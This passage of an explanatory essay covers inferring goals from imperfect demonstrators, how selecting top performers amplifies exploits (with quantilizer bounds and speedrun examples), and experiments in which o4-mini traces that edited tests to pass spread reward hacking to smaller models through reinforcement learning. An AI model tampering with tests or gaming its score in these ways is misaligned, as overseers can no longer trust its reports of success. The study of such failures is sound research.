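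In the park example, suppose the walker chooses between the two routes according to the noisy-rational model. The log-odds of the shortcut (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the path's) then equal β(2 + f). If the walker takes the shortcut in 88% of walks, the log-odds are 2. An observer who knows that β is 1 can calculate that f is 0, which means the walker is indifferent to the flowers.

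If the observer doesn't know β, many combinations fit equally well, including a walker with a negative β, who hates the flowers but tends to choose the worse route. A second park, where the path is four steps longer than the shortcut instead of two, tells them apart:

| β | f | Shortcuts in the first park | Shortcuts in the second park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
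| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 95% |
| −1 | −4 | 88% | 50% |

This assumes that the walker's mistakes follow the formula, that β and f are the same in both parks, and that each step always subtracts 1 point. The fixed step penalty gives the observer a known quantity to measure the others against. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse a similar case mathematically. They confirm that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, and they resolve the ambiguity for problems with entropy regularisation, where the demonstrator's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour.

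Suppose the walker crosses the park at night and has never noticed the flowers. The walker still takes shortcuts in the proportions that fit f = 0 in both parks, and more walks only make the observer surer that the walker doesn't care about the flowers. On seeing them by day, the same person might be horrified. One of the observer's modest-looking assumptions, that the walker knows about the flowers, is false, and the data can't reveal this.

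The assumptions don't have to be exactly right, however. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias, but not its strength, often did much better than one who assumed random noise. An observer could even mistake one form of short-sightedness for another and still do better than the one who assumed noise.

Another option is to consider several possible rewards rather than settle on one. Ramachandran and Amir developed a method that combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to give each possible reward a probability. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but where the behaviour doesn't favour one reward over another, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior knowledge.

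Language models could be a source of such knowledge, since they have learned a great deal about what people usually want. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalls an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a beautiful house of cards. She no longer worries that the system will lack this knowledge, because a language model can predict that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. She is concerned that developers still train systems on human feedback and have no reliable way to make this knowledge the training target. In one of her examples, a model gave opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether the user asked for an explanation.

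So modest assumptions can be enough when the task is narrow and mistakes are either random or of a type the designer knows. The assumption that top performers act optimally for the company's goal is much stronger, and the company has to check it with information from outside the recordings, such as traffic law or a safety reviewer's judgement.

### What imperfect demonstrators add

In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a demonstrator's goal can be easier to infer when the demonstrator is irrational than when it is perfectly rational, although they had expected the opposite. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random noise. In small, randomly generated environments, seven of the eight made the goal easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided that the irrationality was of the right strength and the observer had enough data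 and knew how the demonstrator was irrational.

In their driving example, a simulated driver has to merge between two other cars and may care a lot or only a little about speed. A driver who plans seven time steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four rewards tested, so the observer learns almost nothing about which reward the driver has. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges. Watching the driver who plans three steps ahead gives about as much information as narrowing four equally likely rewards down to two.

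Competent people with different goals often act the same way because the situation offers only one good option. Their mistakes can still vary with the goal. In the park, a perfect walker takes the shortcut every time, whether f is 0 or 10. A noisy walker with β = 1 takes it 88% of the time when f is 0 and virtually always when f is 10.

The best people to learn a goal from may not be the best people to copy, since a clone of a short-sighted driver would leave the road as well. The benefit also depends on the observer's knowledge of the bias, which the simulated observers had because Chan and colleagues had programmed the biases.

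Comparing people of different skill can also help rule out possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, such as a racing team's professionals, test drivers and trainees. The observer knows a limit on how far each weaker demonstrator's results fall short of the best. A reward fits this information only if it makes the best demonstrator optimal and keeps the others within their limits.

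Suppose a second walker in the park goes round by the path, and the observer knows that this route is at most 3 points worse than the best one. The shortcut is better than the path by 2 + f points, so 2 + f is at most 3 and f is at most 1. The first walker's behaviour showed that f is at least −2. Together, the two walkers' choices limit f to between −2 and 1, which rules out the theory that the first walker came to the park for the flowers, with f = 10.

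The second walker helps only if they act differently from the first and still come close to the best result. If both walkers took the shortcut, or if the limit were 100 points, the observer would learn little or nothing from the second. Poiani and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards can shrink considerably when both conditions hold, but estimating that set takes more data than it does with a single expert.

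A company that keeps only its 50 fastest drivers discards this information. Average drivers who stop at every sign and lose only a little by doing so are evidence that rolling through stop signs can't be worth much. But they can't show that rolling through is wrong, because the method still assumes that the best demonstrator is optimal. The limits also have to be measured against the true goal. If the company bases them on parcels per hour, it has already assumed that parcels per hour is the goal, which is what it was trying to find out.

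### Performing and teaching

Short-sighted drivers reveal their goals by accident, but people who know that a machine is learning from them can do so on purpose. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person making coffee while a robot watches. Making the coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, because it never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

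"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the interaction between a person and a robot as a two-player game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward, so the robot gains by learning what the person wants and the person gains by teaching it. In one version, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot works alone.

In one worked example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person can make two items in any combination. A robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

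Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who is just performing makes two staples. A robot that assumes the person is performing can infer only that θ is below 0.5. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the average of the remaining values is 0.25, and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

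When both players allow for this, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A company that ranked demonstrations in this game by their immediate value would discard the most useful ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a map with areas of higher and lower reward. In the expert demonstration, the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. In the teaching demonstration, the demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations inferred the reward more accurately and collected more reward afterwards. They did best when the algorithm assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. They learned nothing if it assumed random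 behaviour, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions fitted the same route.

Real people adjust their behaviour in a similar way. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modelled how people should act when deliberately teaching a task, and two experiments with human participants supported the model's predictions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from people showing a task than from people just doing it, even though these algorithms assume that the person is just doing it.

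Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a demonstrator's pauses, repetitions and exaggerations help the observer tell the essential parts of an action from the incidental ones. This depends on both people understanding that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. Behavioural cloning does not infer that intent, so it would presumably copy the pauses and exaggerations as part of the task.

Teaching a machine also appears to be a separate skill. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues asked 28 people to move a robot arm by hand to teach it jobs such as packing boxes and setting a table. Over a three-hour session, the participants became faster and better at breaking the jobs into parts that the robot could reuse, even in jobs they hadn't taught before. They watched an expert's video after each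 job, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. Previous teaching experience was not significantly linked to how well people divided up the jobs.

Most of the data in the earlier examples comes from people doing a task. The Go players wanted to win, and Meta's employees were trying to get through their work. The contractors who write model answers and explain what makes them good are teaching, so scoring highly at the job itself is only indirect evidence that someone is the right person to hire.

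### Learning whom to follow

Keeping only good demonstrators can also hide the difference between pursuing a goal and following someone who pursues it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to navigate a simulated world by "cultural transmission", or picking up knowledge from another player, and what happened when the other player was a bad guide.

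*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes an agent that had to visit a set of coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert that knew the order was sometimes present, so the agent could follow it instead of guessing. The developers gave the agent a memory and made it pay attention to the expert. They also varied the surroundings and made the expert drop out during training, so that the agent would remember what it had seen. The agent learned to visit the spheres in the right order after the expert had gone.

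The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order and never dropped out. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next, losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and look for the right order itself.

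The reward in training was correct. The agent was never rewarded for following anyone, and it had clearly learned to find its way around obstacles. But every partner it met in training had known the right order, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour whenever a partner was there. Shah and colleagues mention the proposed remedy of training the agent with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective. That range has to include bad guides for the agent to learn to recognise them.

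This agent was trained with reinforcement learning and chose while acting whether to follow its partner, so the case isn't direct evidence about cloning from a filtered dataset. Shah and colleagues also caution that many of their examples were designed to show this type of failure and provide little evidence of how common it is. This example, however, was found in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

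People are selective about whom they copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, review evidence that children prefer to copy adults even when another child knows more about the task. Their own experiment tested whether people choose to copy someone who wants the same things they do.

In one online study, 150 adults in the UK played a game in which they collected coloured gems. Each participant had one of two sets of values for the gems and watched simulated agents, some with the same values and some with different ones. When the game hid the gems and showed only which way each agent went, 87.5% of participants followed the agent that shared their values. When new gems of unknown value appeared, 69% followed that agent in the first round and 76% in the second.

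Another group had to choose which of two unfamiliar agents to follow. Their only clue was that one of the two had made the same choices as an earlier agent who shared the participant's values. In the first round, 66% followed the right agent, but in the second the share fell to 53%, no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. Many participants wrote that they had chosen at random, so the figures may understate what attentive people can do.

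Ranking the agents by skill would not have helped in this game, because every agent took the best possible route to the gem it valued most.

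## How selecting for results spreads unintended strategies

A driver who rolls through stop signs delivers slightly more parcels per hour than an equally good driver who stops. If a company scores drivers by parcels per hour and keeps only the highest scorers, it will keep a disproportionate number who roll through. Rolling through is an exploit, meaning a strategy that raises the score without serving the intended goal. An exploit that very few drivers use can become common among the drivers the company selects.

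### From 4% to 48%

Suppose a share p of all demonstrators use an exploit, and the company keeps the top share q. Let s be the share of exploit users who make the cut. Then

share of exploit users among those kept = p × s / q

The numerator is the share of the workforce that uses the exploit and makes the cut, and the denominator is the share that makes the cut. Since s is at most 1, the fraction is at most p/q.

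If 40 of the delivery company's 1,000 drivers break traffic rules to save time, p is 4%. The company keeps the fastest 50, so q is 5%. If 24 of the rule-breakers are among those 50, s is 60% and their share of the group is 0.04 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 48%. If all 40 were among them, their share would be 80%, the maximum possible.

Cloning matches the proportions in its data. If the 24 always rolled through stop signs and the others never did, a policy trained on equal amounts of driving from each of these 50 drivers would roll through 48% of stop signs. A policy trained on all 1,000 drivers would roll through 4%.

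The rule-breakers' share grows twelvefold because they are 12 times as likely to be selected as the average driver (60% against 5%). An exploit with no effect on the score would stay at about 4%, and a habit that lowers the score, such as getting lost, would become rarer. Selection therefore spreads faults that raise the score.

The effect grows as the cut gets stricter. The next table assumes that scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that breaking the rules adds about 2.2 standard deviations to a driver's score, which is the advantage needed for 24 of the 40 rule-breakers to reach the top 50.

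| Selection fraction (q) | Drivers kept | Share who break rules | Ceiling (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 18% | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 31% | 40% |
| 5% | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 86% | 100% |

Longer records make this problem worse, because averaging over many shifts reduces the effect of luck but not the advantage from breaking the rules. If luck accounts for half the variance in single-shift scores within each group, ranking drivers by nine-shift averages raises the rule-breakers' share of the top 50 from 48% to about 64%.

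An exploit can also spread when no driver uses it habitually. Suppose everyone breaks the rules on 4% of shifts. Ranking drivers by their long-run averages wouldn't change that share much, because all drivers break the rules equally often. But if the company ranks individual shifts and keeps the top 5%, up to 80% of those shifts could involve rule-breaking.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found the same ceiling while looking for an alternative to AI systems that always choose the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of such a system trying to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would likely take. It ranks them by expected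 score and picks one at random from the top share q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies quantilization to human demonstrations. The designer ranks the demonstrations by score and trains a system to imitate the top fraction q. In these terms, a company that clones its top 5% of performers is building an approximate quantilizer. When q is 100%, this is ordinary imitation, and as q approaches zero, the system does only the highest-scoring thing anyone demonstrated.

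The proof of the ceiling is short. Let D(a) be the share of all demonstrations that show behaviour a, and Q(a) its share after selection. Selection discards some demonstrations and scales up the rest by a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now give each behaviour a hidden cost, which is harm that the score leaves out and is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by that cost and adding up over all behaviours gives

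average hidden cost after selection ≤ average hidden cost before selection / q

Imitating the top 10% can therefore do at most 10 times as much harm on average as imitating everyone, and imitating the top 1% at most 100 times as much. If harm is 1 for people who use an exploit and 0 for everyone else, the average harm before selection is p, the share of people who use the exploit. The average among the top fraction q is at most p/q.

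The limit also applies to rare disasters. If each of the 40 rule-breakers causes $1,000 of damage a month, the average over all 1,000 drivers is $40, and the average for the top 5%, the 50 fastest, can't exceed $800. If one driver causes $40,000 of damage and nobody else causes any, the overall average is still $40. If that driver is among the 50 fastest, their average is $800.

If people almost never do something, moderate selection from their behaviour can't make it common, however badly designed the score is. MIRI gives the example of reducing cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A maximiser scored only on cancer might do this, but a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

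For someone choosing q, the same formula is a warning. In Carey's version of the theorem, the guaranteed result is the average score of the demonstrations kept, minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost across all demonstrations. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and k is half a point:

| Selection fraction (q) | Average score of those kept | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
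|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 108.0 | 1.0 | 107.0 |
| 20% | 114.0 | 2.5 | 111.5 |
| 10% | 117.5 | 5.0 | 112.5 |
| 5% | 120.6 | 10.0 | 110.6 |
| 1% | 126.7 | 50.0 | 76.7 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 9 points to the average score but 45 points to the possible hidden harm. The guarantee is best when selecting about the top 10%, or about the top third if k were 2 points. These are worst cases, and the actual harm could be much lower, but a company that can't measure it doesn't know how much lower.

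### When the limit doesn't hold

A limit of 20 times the usual harm is useful only if the usual harm is small. If 40% of drivers rolled through stop signs, p/q would be 8, and the limit would rule out nothing. That share can also change once drivers know about the selection. If the company pays a bonus to the drivers it copies, more drivers have a reason to break the rules.

The theorem also requires a cap on how much good the score can leave out. Suppose the 40 rule-breakers each do $1,000 of unmeasured harm, while 40 slow drivers each do $1,000 of unmeasured good by checking on elderly customers. The unmeasured effects average zero across the workforce. But the top 50 include 24 rule-breakers and none of the slow drivers, so their unmeasured effects average a loss of $480 per driver. Carey shows that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee,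 because any selection might remove the good that was balancing the harm.

Repeated choices are another difficulty. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and according to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, correlations between separate episodes can multiply the harm. Suppose an accident happens only if drivers take a certain risk in the same van two days running. If they take the risk on 4% of days, independently, the accident happens 0.16% of the time. If the company selects each day's behaviour separately and the share rises to the 80% ceiling, the accident happens 64% of the time. That is 400 times as often, although selection can make a single choice at most 20 times as common. Ranking complete two-day records would restore the limit of 20.

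The calculation also assumes that an action does the same harm whether a person or a machine takes it. A risky trade that is harmless when one person makes it may cause a crash when thousands of copies of a system make it at once.

Finally, the theorem describes a perfect copy of the selected behaviour, but a real policy learns from a limited sample and makes errors. Carey tested how much this matters in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey treated this as unwanted and penalised it when judging the results, but trained the systems only on the game's own score or on recordings of human players.

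In all three tasks, reinforcement learning achieved a high score by gaming it, and policies cloned from the top-scoring demonstrations served the true goal better. But selecting the top scorers clearly improved on cloning all the demonstrations only in a task where a simulated robot had to hop forward, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. In the other two tasks, selection did somewhat worse, even though one of them, Video Pinball, was the only task where the theorem's assumption about hidden effects held. The loss of data may be one reason, since the top 10% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

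### Exploits that nobody demonstrated

Filtered cloning can spread an exploit only if someone demonstrated it, but reinforcement learning can find new ones. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called R2D3 on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. For each task, it had 100 human demonstrations and could practise by trial and error.

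In one task, a door stayed open only while a block touched a sensor on the wall. All three demonstrators used the intended solution, which was to stack two blocks so that one rested against the sensor, then walk through the door and collect an apple. R2D3 instead exploited a bug. When it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active even after the block lost contact.

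Here p was zero, so p/q was zero whatever the value of q, and filtering the demonstrations could not have prevented the exploit. Pure cloning didn't find the bug, but it also learned none of the eight tasks, while R2D3 learned six. Good demonstrations may have helped R2D3 find the bug. A version without demonstrations never earned any reward, and in two other tasks the researchers saw demonstrations steer R2D3 towards the relevant objects early in training.

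AlphaGo and AlphaStar both started with imitation and continued with reinforcement learning, while R2D3 mixed the two more closely. In systems like these, reinforcement learning may still discover an exploit even if a company removes every exploit from the demonstrations, so cleaning the data is only a partial safeguard.

### The fastest way to finish a game

Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, have argued for years about which exploits to allow. They have settled the matter partly by keeping separate rankings. Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* that a player in an "any%" run may reach the ending by any means, including bugs in the game's code. A "glitchless" run should largely follow the developers' intentions, and a "100%" run requires the player to complete the game fully.

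The differences can be enormous. Forward and colleagues describe a run in which a player called SethBling finished Super Mario World in 45 seconds without completing a single level. He jumped and threw shells to move objects on the first level to exact positions, which put a chosen value into the console's memory. He then triggered a bug that made the game treat this value as the location of its next instruction, which took it to the closing credits.

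A developer who wants a program that plays the levels as customers would has no use for this demonstration, even though it takes extraordinary skill. It would be excellent material for someone studying software security. Forward and colleagues analysed 237 glitches in four Mario games and found seven kinds of programming weakness missing from current catalogues of software faults.

Who counts as the best speedrunner depends on the category. The fastest any% player is the right model for a system whose only goal is to reach the ending by any means. Go is similar because any legal way of winning counts. Most employers want something closer to a glitchless run, but would have trouble writing down its rules.

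Speedrunners of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time admit that they also find it hard to define a glitch, according to Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*. They vote on the rules and publish a list of allowed and banned techniques. They have two kinds of glitchless any% run, one less restrictive than the other.

Many disputed techniques use features that work as the programmers intended. For example, the hero walks faster backwards than forwards. A player can jump off a ledge holding a bomb and let the explosion push the hero further, or let the hero die on purpose because the game brings him back at a location that may be closer to the next objective. Ricksand adopts the YouTuber EZScape's distinction, which calls these "exploits" and reserves "glitch" for mechanics that nobody intended. But if the goal is just to finish quickly, dying to avoid a long walk serves that goal well.

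### When the expert has found a better way

The calculation for the 40 rule-breakers would also apply to 40 drivers who had discovered a better way to load a van. If 24 of them made the top 50, a method used by 4% of the workforce would appear in 48% of the training data. Spreading such discoveries is the main reason to copy top performers. A company that includes more drivers in the training data to keep exploits rare will also dilute good methods that few people know.

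Designers often don't know the best way to do the job, so the intended goal needn't include the method they had in mind. Head office may never have considered which entrance to use at each building, but would welcome the information. A filter that removed all unexpected behaviour would remove this knowledge along with the habit of rolling through stop signs.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) reports that game developers have patched their games in response to speedrunning records, but have also deliberately preserved exploits and consulted speedrunners during development. Several studios said that analysing speedruns had influenced their design decisions.

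Fujinuma and colleagues' own experiments suggest that staying close to a known solution can keep an AI agent from finding a much better one. They asked agents based on large language models to finish a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, in as few frames as possible. The agents had 200 turns to write and revise a complete list of button presses. When they started from an example of a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames, all seven models finished within 12% of that time. Six of them also tried the level without the example, and five finished between 3.8 and 4.9 times faster than they had with it. The sixth, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it had the example.

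The agents moved beyond the slow example run when they could test more versions. With up to 200 tries per turn, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 9,428 frames to 1,847, within 7% of the human record. The agents were revising an example rather than training on it, so this is only indirect evidence about cloning. Still, a company that insists on its own planned method could lose a lot of performance in the same way as agents that stay close to a slow example.

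Surprising methods deserve the most trust when the score measures everything that matters. The score does this in SuperTux, where any valid run with fewer frames is better, but not in parcel delivery.

### Telling an innovation from an exploit

Ricksand considers several ways to decide which techniques belong in a glitchless run, and most have a counterpart in the workplace. One is to allow any technique the rules permit. If the rules of a video game are its code, this allows every glitch and even cheat codes. Written rules are more useful in driving, because traffic law clearly forbids rolling through a stop sign. But no set of rules covers every way to do a job badly.

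Another option is to accept whatever practitioners accept. Ricksand objects that this is arbitrary, since the same run could set a record or be invalid depending on when the player completes it. This standard would also allow rolling stops, which many competent drivers make when the road is empty. A recall notice from NHTSA (2022), the American road-safety regulator, covers 53,822 Teslas whose driver-assistance software could take them through an all-way stop without stopping first. The recall shows that a common human habit can be unacceptable in a machine. It is not evidence that a system learned the habit from human drivers, because Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the behaviour as a feature that a software update introduced and that worked only under certain conditions.

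Ricksand proposes allowing a technique if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. This allows the bomb jump, because explosions push people in that world, but rules out walking through solid walls, which people there normally can't do. At work, a similar test is whether a method improves the result or only the measurement. If a driver scans parcels as delivered before leaving the depot, the score goes up but no parcel arrives sooner. The company can detect this by measuring the result another way, such as asking customers when their parcels came.

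Rolling through stop signs passes that test, because the parcels do arrive sooner. To detect the problem, the company has to look for harm the score doesn't measure. It could compare near misses, complaints and vehicle damage between drivers who use the method and drivers on the same routes who don't. For rare accidents, it may need a safety expert's judgement instead, since a few months of records could easily contain none.

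Players also judge a method largely by whether it hurts someone else. Backus (2025) interviewed six experienced players for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, and they objected to people exploiting bugs when it spoiled the game for others. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sample was small and included some of the researcher's acquaintances, but Backus cites an earlier study in which players also saw cheating as something done to another player.

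Asking whether people would use the method openly can also help. Ricksand uses a distinction from the philosophy of sport between a cheat, who tries to avoid detection, and a player who commits a foul expecting to be penalised. A driver will happily load the van in an unusual order in front of a supervisor, but will probably avoid rolling through stop signs while the supervisor is there. Hiding a method is a useful warning sign, but people can be open about a harmful habit if everyone around them shares it.

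When these tests disagree, the company can describe the method and its effects to the people who commissioned the system and ask whether they want the method used. Their answer may reflect their own interests. Backus recounts how a game developer patched a bug that let players avoid paying for items and gain an unfair advantage, but called another bug a feature when it only helped players collect materials a little faster. A delivery company might approve of a shortcut whose risks fall mainly on cyclists, so it should also ask someone who represents cyclists.

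Applied to four ways of saving time, the tests give these results:

| Method | Do parcels arrive sooner? | Cost outside the score | Would drivers do it openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the van in the order of the stops | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Rolling through stop signs | Yes | Danger to other people | Probably not |
| Scanning parcels as delivered at the depot | No | False records and misled customers | No |
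| Leaving parcels with a neighbour | Usually | Some customers object | Yes |

The company can copy the first method and exclude the next two. Whether to copy the last method depends on what customers have agreed to, a question about the goal that the company can't answer from driving logs.

Any check for rule-breaking should come before the ranking, so that honest drivers can take the places of those it excludes. The check also has to be fairly thorough. Suppose an inspector catches 30 of the 40 rule-breakers, and the company then picks the fastest 50 of the remaining 970 drivers. With the same bell curves as before, the ten undetected rule-breakers would take about seven of the 50 places. They would then supply 14% of the training data, more than three times the rule-breakers' 4% share of the original workforce.

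## Experiments in which filtered demonstrations passed on exploits

The demonstrators in the following experiments are AI models, not people. They solve arithmetic and programming problems, and a model then trains on the solutions that pass a filter. Researchers can measure the score and true success separately by scoring a solution on tests the demonstrator can tamper with, then privately checking whether it solves the problem. A delivery company can't make the same comparison for its drivers unless it knows about every rule they broke.

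Some of the findings should carry over to human demonstrators, because a filter that checks only results will keep a person's exploit as readily as a machine's, and cloning reproduces whatever passes the filter. Other findings may not carry over. The learners are language models, which had probably already been trained on plenty of text about cheating on tests. The demonstrations also include written reasoning, which a driving log doesn't. And two of the three main experiments involve reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence about cloning alone.

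### Countdown with a loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task based on the arithmetic game Countdown. The player must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7.

The model receives one file with a problem and another with a test of the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the problem, or it can alter either file so that a wrong answer passes. The score is 1 if the test passes in the returned files. True success is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. An exploit is a response that passes the test without solving the original problem.

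The experiment had four steps:

1. OpenAI's model o4-mini produced about 16,000 traces, each consisting of a summary of its reasoning and its edited files.
2. The researchers discarded the traces that failed the test, which is common practice, and kept 15,599.
3. They trained smaller models to imitate the remaining traces.
4. They gave these models reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, with rewards for passing the test and for correct formatting. True success played no part in the reward.

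About 1.2% of the remaining traces, or roughly 190, were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

The filter kept about 97% of the traces, so by the p/q calculation it could hardly have changed the exploits' share. But it removed about 400 traces that failed the test and kept the exploits, so the remaining traces showed o4-mini cheating whenever it didn't solve the problem.

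### From 1.2% to 96%

After imitation alone, the models almost never used exploits, as expected from data that was nearly 99% honest. Reinforcement learning then quickly made exploits common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, ended up using exploits in 96% of its responses when it always gave its most likely output, and in 85% when it sampled with some randomness. The newer Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Both models solved fewer problems honestly as their use of exploits rose.

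When Khalifa and colleagues gave the two models the same reinforcement learning without o4-mini's traces, neither learned to exploit the task. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit that the model tries. Each training step included eight attempts at each of 32 problems, or 256 attempts. A model that exploits the task in 1.2% of attempts will try about three exploits per step, while one that does so once in a million attempts will need about 4,000 steps to try its first.

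The training method then compares the eight attempts at each problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts passes the test with an exploit and the other seven fail. Counting only the reward for passing the test, the exploit's advantage is about 2.6. If six of the other attempts solve the problem honestly and one fails, it is only about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces the exploit most on problems that the model can't yet solve, which is also where o4-mini had tended to cheat.

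The traces may also have taught a particular way of cheating. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploits tampered with the test, while those of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered exploits through reinforcement learning without any traces, always changed the problem. This fits the idea that models copy the form of an exploit, but the models also differ in size, so the traces may not fully explain the result.

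### The models that resisted

Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without traces, two still learned to exploit the task, while the other six got better at solving it. After training on the traces, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still almost never used exploits, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B used them less than 20% of the time.

To test whether the resistant models had simply seen too few exploits, the researchers trained three small models on sets of exactly 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The 20% sets needed 400 exploits, about twice as many as the original filtered data contained, so some must have been repeats or new examples.

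All three models took longer to start exploiting the task when only 5% of the traces were exploits. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached an exploit rate of about 80% with each of the three shares of exploit traces. With the 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached roughly 45% to 52% with the higher shares.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of exploits matters, not the amount of data. But in a set of fixed size, a higher proportion also means more exploits, so this test alone can't separate the two. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 190 exploits among 15,599 traces and stayed below 20%. In the smaller set, it was trained on only 100 exploits among 2,000 traces and reached 80%. This suggests that honest examples dilute the effect of bad ones, although the larger set also gave the model much more training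 on the task.

Imitating mostly honest examples may even have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to exploit the task. It did so about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but about 19% of the time when it had first imitated traces that were 95% honest. The two figures come from different measurements, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Model families also differed in other experiments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Training on some types made OpenAI's GPT-OSS models much more likely to use others. Alibaba's Qwen models clearly improved at exploits they had not been trained on only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat.

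### Exploits on other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of their models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Another AI model classified each solution that passed the visible tests as either a genuine attempt or one tailored to those tests. Its classifications agreed moderately to substantially with those of human judges.

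Before this training, about 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions were exploits. After imitation and reinforcement learning on Countdown, 38% were. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after imitation to 17% after reinforcement learning. On a harder set of problems, the final shares were between 10% and 14%.

In Countdown, the models had mostly learned to tamper with a test, but on HumanEval they wrote programs that worked only for the visible examples. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to pursue the score rather than a single exploit. The prompts may have encouraged this tendency. In both tasks, the prompts told the model to return edited versions of both files and stressed that the reward or grade depended only on passing the test. This could be taken as permission to edit the test, though most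 models trained without the traces did not treat it that way.

### Removing the exploits, or penalising them

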